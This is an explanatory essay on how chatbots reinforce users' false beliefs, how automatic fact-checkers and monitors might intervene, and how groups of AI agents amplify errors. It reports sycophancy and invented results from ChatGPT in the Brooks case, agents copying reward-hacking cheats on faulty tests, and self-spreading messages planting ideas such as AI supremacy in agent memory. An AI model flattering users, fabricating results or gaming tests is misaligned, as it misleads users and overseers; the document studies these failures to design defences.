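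*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts how Brooks consulted Google's chatbot Gemini twice. The first time, Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein. Although this reply was conditional, Brooks took it back to ChatGPT, which wholeheartedly agreed. About a week later, he realised that his earlier questions had been leading. He opened a new chat, described the work as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

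ChatGPT defended the theory against that reply, and for half an hour Brooks passed each chatbot's arguments to the other. Gemini answered every rebuttal until ChatGPT admitted that the results were invented. A single inserted note couldn't have done this, because it would have left ChatGPT's defense unanswered.

The fresh conversation probably mattered more than the change of chatbot. The Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the original chat and had them write the next reply. Both went along with the theory, as ChatGPT had. Some newer models might not do so, since *DelusionEval* found wide differences between them. A new ChatGPT chat may not start fresh, because ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations unless the user turns its memory off.

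Brooks's case shows that a belief reinforced by weeks of validation can give way to outside evidence within an hour. It can't show how often that happens, partly because someone who asked a second chatbot and came away more convinced would be less likely to tell a journalist. It also doesn't isolate the cause. By the time of the second query, dozens of experts had ignored Brooks's messages, which already troubled him, and he had changed his wording.

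Two other men recognised their own situation in news about Brooks. One told Peoria Public Radio (2026) that he was only a few paragraphs into the Times article when he realised the same thing had happened to him. CBS News reports that the other, who had been building a therapy chatbot, saw a television segment. The news explained how chatbots lead people into beliefs like theirs, which a fact-check of the belief itself would leave out. It did not cover either man's own project, and neither man's chatbot had chosen it.

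Users often reject concern from people close to them. When Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT told Brooks that not everyone was ready for what he had seen. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine interviewees who had been through similar episodes had also rejected concerns from those around them, including relatives. So evidence from outside the conversation isn't enough if the chatbot can explain it away.

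### How many outside facts it would take

The factual sycophant that Chandra and colleagues simulated gives a way to estimate how much a separate checker would have to supply. In the version that flatters the user in every round, the bot picks one of two true facts, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5. Suppose a checker adds q facts per round, chosen without regard to her opinion. Like the bot's own unflattering reports, each one moves her 0.2 of a step towards the truth on average. If she gives the truth probability p:

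mean shift per round = ln(1.5) × (0.2q + 0.96p − 0.28)

These figures are calculated from the model's settings and are not findings about people. With no checker, the tipping point below which true facts lead her away from the truth is about 29%. One outside fact per round lowers it to about 8%, and 1.4 facts per round remove it. If each of the checker's facts moves her only half as far, removing it takes 2.8 facts per round.

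If the bot has ten facts to choose from instead of two, the expression in brackets becomes roughly 0.2q + 1.99p − 0.99, and the checker has to work much harder:

| | Bot chooses from 2 facts | Bot chooses from 10 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping point with no checker | 29% | 50% |
| Tipping point with one outside fact per round | 8% | 40% |
| Outside facts per round that remove it | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| The same, if she gives them half weight | 2.8 | 9.9 |

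Even without the tipping point, recovery can be slow. Suppose a user is 99% sure of the falsehood, her bot chooses from two facts, and her checker adds two per round. If every round moved her by the average amount, she would need about 50 rounds, or about 100 outside facts, to get back to even odds. But two independent facts as strong as Martin's million-square test, which cuts the odds tenfold, would get her there at once. A checker therefore does better to find one or two decisive facts than to keep adding weak ones, though no number of facts will help if the user gives them no weight.

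### What an automatic checker would do

Brooks had to think to ask Gemini, and then ask it fairly. A tool that automatically inserted outside evidence and fact-checks into the conversation would do both for him. Existing systems perform several of the necessary steps, but for other purposes.

A separate model can monitor a conversation as it happens and decide when to step in. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes one that reads each message with everything before it and judges whether the user is forming a one-sided attachment to the chatbot. For false beliefs, the signal would be a claim that gets stronger over several turns without new evidence, as when Martin's "in principle" disappeared. The system should step in sooner if the user plans to act, as with Martin's letter to the bank.

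Constant agreement is easy to detect. According to Milton, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler ran the company's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. The tools flagged unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and flattery about Brooks's uniqueness in 91%. But a detector that flags one very bad conversation may also flag many harmless ones.

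The inserter has to read the conversation to find the claim, and reading weeks of agreement can bias what it looks up. Splitting the work between two models would help. One would turn the claim into a neutral question, such as "How long does Fermat's method take on a 2048-bit RSA key?", and the other would receive only that question. The first model could still write a leading question, as Brooks did at first, so developers would need to test that step separately.

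*Which claims it judges.* Many of the things people say in these conversations have no verdict.

| What the user says | What the inserter should do |
|---|---|
| "My pattern works for any two odd primes." | Confirm it and explain why |
| "It breaks real bank encryption." | Say that it doesn't, with the number of squares and a test he can run |
| "Nobody has thought of this before." | Show earlier work if it finds any; otherwise say only that the search found none |
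| "The bank hasn't replied because it's frightened." | Give no verdict; mention ordinary reasons for silence and what would tell them apart |
| "I was chosen to find this." | Give no verdict, and leave the reply to a system designed for distress |
| "You understand me better than my wife does." | Stay out of it |

"Unverified" would be a poor label for an unfalsifiable claim, because it suggests that someone might still prove the claim. If the belief depends on a factual claim, the inserter can check that instead.

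The note should quote the claim it checked, so that Martin can't mistake a verdict on his pattern for a verdict on encryption. It should also give the reason for its verdict and a source. The social network X lets users ask its chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Some of the 22 participants in a design study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), said they trusted an automatic checker more when they could see its reasoning.

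Confirming the true part also matters. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for Grok to fact-check posts from early 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, so people doubt true claims about as often as false ones. They also cite a four-country survey in which people were more willing to engage with fact-checks that confirmed a claim than with ones that refuted it. A note to Martin could honestly begin by confirming what he has right.

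### Most alarms would be false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 escalates, close to the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion. An excellent detector might catch 95% of these conversations and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 that escalate and flag 1,998 of the 99,900 that don't, so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 alerts would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

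Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Wrongly flagging 2% of a billion users would affect 20 million people.

How much false alarms matter depends on what an alert does. If it displays a warning that the user may be losing touch with reality, it will insult about 21 people for each one it describes correctly. If it only starts a claim check, and the user sees a note only when the check finds something false, users won't notice most false alarms.

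The checker makes mistakes too. Suppose it wrongly labels one true claim in ten as false and correctly identifies nine false claims in ten. If the harmless conversations it checks each contain one true claim, it will insert about 200 wrong notes and about 86 right ones. It could reduce the wrong notes by adding notes only when the evidence is very clear, but it would then miss some people in Martin's position. Every version would also need software that reads private conversations, most of which are harmless.

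### How people respond to an AI's verdict

Wrong notes matter because people believe them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and began each answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Participants used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version in the first study, and chose one of the two in the second.

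| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot gave a wrong verdict on a true headline, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually reduced trust too, even in true headlines, so it isn't a harmless default. The researchers configured the chatbots for fact-checking and told them to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. The chatbots then labelled 80–91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the study. No participants rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so some of the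 change in trust may come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), tested a less accurate checker. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines but only 15% of true ones. Its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT called them false, and false headlines more when it was unsure. Current models are far more accurate, but in both experiments people followed the checker's mistakes.

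A fact-checking note that rejected too much of Martin's method could be as damaging as his own mistake of believing too much of it. If the note called the whole method false, he could multiply two small primes, see the pattern work again and conclude that the checker was incompetent.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found in *@Grok Is This True?* that accurate AI fact-checks improved beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised messages from an AI bot moved further towards the truth than a control group did.

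The record on X is harder to interpret. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite later figures from the same team, based on 188 posts, of 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the professionals. Competent people evidently disagree about many posts. A claim about how many squares an ordinary key requires is much easier to judge, and an inserter could be limited to claims of that kind.

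### Notes that a crowd approves

X's Community Notes system also guards against a single checker's mistakes. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and a note appears to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them wrote 52% of the notes that appeared in June 2026.

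That program, which Miller and colleagues run for X's owner, works much as an inserter would have to. It starts with posts that users have questioned and predicts which of them could get a useful note. It drafts several notes, or none if it can't find good sources, and filters out the weak ones. It later deletes notes that raters dislike, but people decide which notes appear.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a different AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher for helpfulness on a 100-point scale. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was about one point. The AI's advantage was larger than usual on posts about health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. This is encouraging because many escalating conversations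 are about these subjects.

But the raters were judging somebody else's post, so their approval shows that a note seems fair to bystanders, not to someone in Martin's position. Most of the other evidence concerns what people share. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Neither figure measures whether the person who wrote the post stopped believing it.

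Crowds also cover few posts. Only 3.3% of those in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed a note. A private conversation has no crowd, and few people would want strangers to rate their chats. One untried option is for raters to approve notes in advance on recurring claims, such as "a chatbot helped me break encryption", and for the inserter to adapt the closest one.

### Whether the checker becomes part of the plot

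Martin already half believes that experts are hiding the weakness in RSA. He might decide that a fact-check from a large technology company is part of the same cover-up and give it no weight. According to the calculation above, no number of facts would then help.

People care who runs a fact-checker. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from the chatbot Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity. When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

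Once people had read the verdict, though, its source made little difference. In the first study, a chatbot that participants saw as politically distant was less persuasive only when it vouched for true headlines that were far from their own views. It reduced trust in false headlines as much as a politically closer chatbot did. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an early report of the experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory, is consistent with this. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), participants rated the AI that argued against the theory 0.41 on average, so few can have seen it as an adversary, and their trust in AI rose after talking to it.

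Tone can make suspicion worse. David Rand, who worked on several of the debunking experiments, told The Wall Street Journal that a condescending AI changed beliefs somewhat less than a neutral one, and that an affirming AI did no better than the neutral one. When participants thought they were talking to a human expert, condescension didn't weaken the effect but made them less interested in talking. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) cites research on the "truth sandwich", a correction that puts the false claim between two statements of fact. Readers in that research were less suspicious of the motives behind a truth sandwich than of those behind a traditional fact-check.

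None of these participants had spent weeks with a chatbot that could explain away the checker's findings. In one of the logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the chatbot treated contrary articles as proof of suppression. When the experts Brooks had written to didn't reply, ChatGPT told him it was because his findings were so serious. A chatbot could also explain away an inserted note in its next message, so whoever inserted the note would have to monitor the next few replies and answer any attempt to dismiss it. Nobody has tested how people in this position react to an inserted fact-check.

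## Whether outside evidence stops AI agents reinforcing one another's errors

Suppose Martin posts his letter, and the bank asks five AI agents to find out whether his method threatens its keys. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The group should be much easier to correct than Martin, because the agents have no personal stake in the discovery and any of them could try the method on one of the bank's public keys within minutes.

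But each agent reads what the others write. If the first reports that the method looks sound, the software copies that sentence into the other four agents' contexts. The agents may also share a memory that outlasts the conversation, and no human is reading along who might find their conclusion absurd.

They may even run on the same model, in which case they will tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies. Still, if five copies of one model agree about Martin's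 method, the bank has closer to one independent opinion than five.

### Conversations with almost nothing to check

The best-known case of AI agents escalating together contains hardly any claims that a fact-checker could judge. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were told little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of tests where the model had a specific task or role, including one that began with plans for a network of darknet servers and ended in fragments of Zen.

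Other companies' models do this too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Four of the models, from four different developers, reached the spiritual stage in the first half and stayed there, but the other three mostly didn't.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to a slight bias that grows because each copy builds on the other's output. If spiritual language became 10% more common with every message, it would be about 17 times as common after 30 messages, though nobody would notice the bias in a single reply.

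Pairing two different models doesn't necessarily stop them reinforcing one another's errors, because one may adopt the other's habits and so provide little independent check. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. A model talking to a copy of itself settled into a recognisable style whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners.

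A fact-checker can do very little with a statement like "all becomes one", and correcting the occasional testable statement wouldn't change the direction of the conversation. Comparing the conversation with the agents' assignment would be more useful, because thirty messages about eternity are easy to flag when the task was to assess a letter about encryption. Letting the agents end the conversation also helped. The two copies of Claude then stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage.

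Newer models drift differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's later tests, lists "performativity" as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 7* of the summary lists uncertainty as the most common topic for Claude Mythos Preview, and 55% of that model's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself.

It is less clear whether any of this does harm. After their conversations, the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed were less likely to endorse mechanical explanations of the world and more likely to say that nature is conscious, although they had received no evidence for either view. But most of them also handled dangerous requests more safely. A conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on one model's safety, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the improvement.

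### Giving up right answers and wrong ones

When a question has a right answer, discussion can lead an agent to replace a wrong answer with the right one (a *beneficial revision*) or the right answer with a wrong one (a *harmful revision*). A group's overall accuracy can hide both kinds of revision, because it stays the same if ten agents improve and ten get worse.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured the two separately. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions on their own. Each model then saw answers from six invented peers, without reasons, and answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six agreed on the right answer or on the same wrong one.

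| Model | Harmful revisions, mixed peers | Harmful revisions, all peers wrong | Beneficial revisions, mixed peers | Beneficial revisions, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

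Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, peers who were all wrong raised harmful revisions by 47 percentage points, while peers who were all right raised beneficial revisions by only 19. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the right answer already had the most votes in the mixed group, so making all the peers right was a smaller change than making them all wrong. With unanimous peers, the rate of harmful revisions was 62.9% and the rate of beneficial revisions was 51.5%. Three of the four models were still easier to mislead, but Qwen followed its peers almost every time in either direction. The models also had to correct themselves on questions they had already missed, which were probably harder.

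Asking the models to think differently didn't solve the problem. Reasoning step by step reduced harmful revisions only when all the peers were wrong, and a final round of reflection made the models less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that models tested on their own gave in to persuasion faster when asked to state their confidence.

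One might instead let agents revise freely and then block the harmful revisions. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is hard. A revision is harmful only if the first answer was right, so the filter must be able to tell which first answers were right. Hu measured how well signals from the models, such as stated confidence and internal activity, separated their right answers from their wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. The reasons a model wrote for changing its mind did no better than chance, scoring 0.46.

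In groups of AI agents, the members' initial answers largely determined the consensus. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the correct consensus 71–100% of the time, compared with 0–32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group size from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Groups of different models did worse than their best member, and a correct minority was usually outvoted.

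### What a check could add to a debate

Hu argues that such a group needs a way to find the answer that doesn't depend on its members' opinions, such as a search, a calculation or a tool. The groups in the study had none of these, so this is a prediction. The mixed-peer rates from Qu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a check might help.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 70 start with the right answer. If 15.6% of those 70 switch to a wrong answer and 32.7% of the other 30 switch to the right one, the group loses about 11 right answers and gains about 10, ending at 69. If a tool tests each change and classifies nine out of ten correctly, the group keeps about 9 of the 10 gains and suffers only 1 of the 11 losses, so it ends at about 78. This assumes that the tool is as reliable on hard questions as on easy ones. Running Martin's method on a large number meets that condition,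 but searching for opinions about it may not.

The other agents also have to give the result enough weight. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If one of the bank's agents discovers how many squares a real key requires, the other four may still outvote it. Putting the result in every agent's context before any of them answers would avoid that problem.

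### One page cited five times

Agents can also become too confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the bank's agents start with even odds that Martin's method threatens its keys. One of them finds a blog post announcing the end of RSA, and such a post is three times as likely to appear if the threat is real. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

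The other four agents then read the same post, and each reports it. If the group treats the five reports as independent, it calculates:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Odds of 243 to 1 equal a probability of 99.6%. The error is in the last four multiplications. Once the group knows what the post contains, another agent is equally likely to cite it whether the claim is true or false, so further citations should leave the odds unchanged. A second reader can confirm that the first didn't misread the post, but even complete certainty about what it contains justifies only 75% confidence in the claim.

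Double counting also makes the group harder to correct. Suppose an agent runs the method on a large number and gets no answer. That result is ten times as likely if the method is too slow to be useful as it is if the method is fast enough.

| How the group counted the post | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 75% | 23% |
| Five times | 99.6% | 96% |

The same failed test should reassure a group that counted correctly, but a group that miscounted would keep preparing to replace the bank's keys. This can happen even if nobody in the second group is stubborn or flattering.

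Source tracking prevents agents from counting one source several times. It records which page each claim came from, which agent opened that page, and where the page got its information. Before combining the evidence, the software groups the claims by origin and counts each origin once. Five articles based on one press release count as one source, but any independent checking by a journalist counts separately.

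The records also have to cover the agents' own writing. One agent might post a summary to a shared folder, a second might cite it, and the first might then take the citation as confirmation. Claims from a model's training need similar treatment. If five copies of one model all "remember" that RSA is broken, they are repeating a single source that nobody can inspect.

Overlapping reports are useful when they are independent. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four simulated scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' areas partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. To work out which scout is lying, an agent has to remember who reported what, and remembering this also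 prevents it from counting the same evidence twice.

### Cheating that spreads after rejection

So far, the bank's agents could test the claim with a reliable tool. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a faulty one. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests it could run. One test expected an incorrect answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the incorrect answer for that input.

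When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid also tried adding a note that the test was faulty, which is close to an inserted fact-check. The note cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

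An honest teammate's warning worked better, provided it came before the system accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated despite a warning in the team chat. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

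These experiments tested what agents do rather than what they believe, and an agent can return the answer that the faulty test expects without treating it as true. Accepted cheats seem to have shown agents both that cheating was allowed and how to do it. Rejecting a cheat withdraws only the permission, because the code stays in the record and still passes the test. Repeating a rejected claim about RSA doesn't help an agent pass a test in this way, so such a claim might spread much less, particularly when the rejection explains what is wrong with it. Still, Vaid's results give developers a reason to doubt that it is enough to mark something as wrong and leave it in view. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

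### Errors that stay in memory

An agent's context disappears when its session ends, so many agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of the next session. A false claim can stay in such a file after agents have corrected it elsewhere. Suppose one of the bank's agents writes "square method confirmed, keys at risk" in the shared memory on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the group runs the test and agrees in the chat that the claim was wrong. On Thursday, the software starts a new agent, which reads the memory file but not the chat. Unless someone has corrected the file, the new agent begins with Tuesday's conclusion.

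Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied how ideas survive this kind of reset. They used a language model to evolve messages that would persuade agents to adopt an idea, save it in their files and pass it on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. In one setup, an agent with the idea met a new agent, and the software then wiped both contexts. The new agent carried the idea to the next meeting only if it had saved the idea in its files. Some messages survived ten such meetings largely intact.

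Other messages changed along the way. One about American dominance became a note about how much the agents depended on their Linux computers. Correction software that searched the files for the original wording would miss these later versions. If each stored claim recorded the entry it came from, the software could trace those links and find every version.

The messages often failed, especially when the idea was harmful. In a six-agent programming team, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the message about AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash was among the models that adopted it. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the system message made agents almost completely immune. But Papadopoulos and colleagues planted only ideologies and goals, so an agent warned about those might still save a mundane false statement about encryption keys. The experiments also did not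 test whether a later correction would reach the stored copies.

When an entry is factually wrong, the software should replace it instead of adding a correction further down, where the next agent may not read it. The software should also look for conclusions that relied on the entry, because deleting "keys at risk" achieves little if the file still contains a schedule for replacing the keys.

### What an operator can repair

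People make many of the same mistakes. They take repetition for confirmation, follow a unanimous group, and keep using information after accepting that it has been corrected. Anthropic notes that human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook facts that only one member has.

Agents are easier to repair than people because an operator can change what they read. The bank could start five new agents with only the letter and the keys, keep their answers apart until each had run the method, and remove the blog post from every context. Opening a new chat clears the chatbot's history, but Martin still remembers the earlier conversation. An operator can also rerun the same group of agents hundreds of times with and without a correction, which nobody could do with Martin.

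Restarting in a new conversation can remove most of the influence of an earlier cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

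A fresh start won't remove an error that comes from the model, since five new copies may misread the letter just as the old ones did. The operator also has to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when all five agents agree and the stored notes support them. Agents can also act on a false conclusion within seconds, and if they have already cancelled the bank's keys, correcting the memory file won't get customers back into their accounts.
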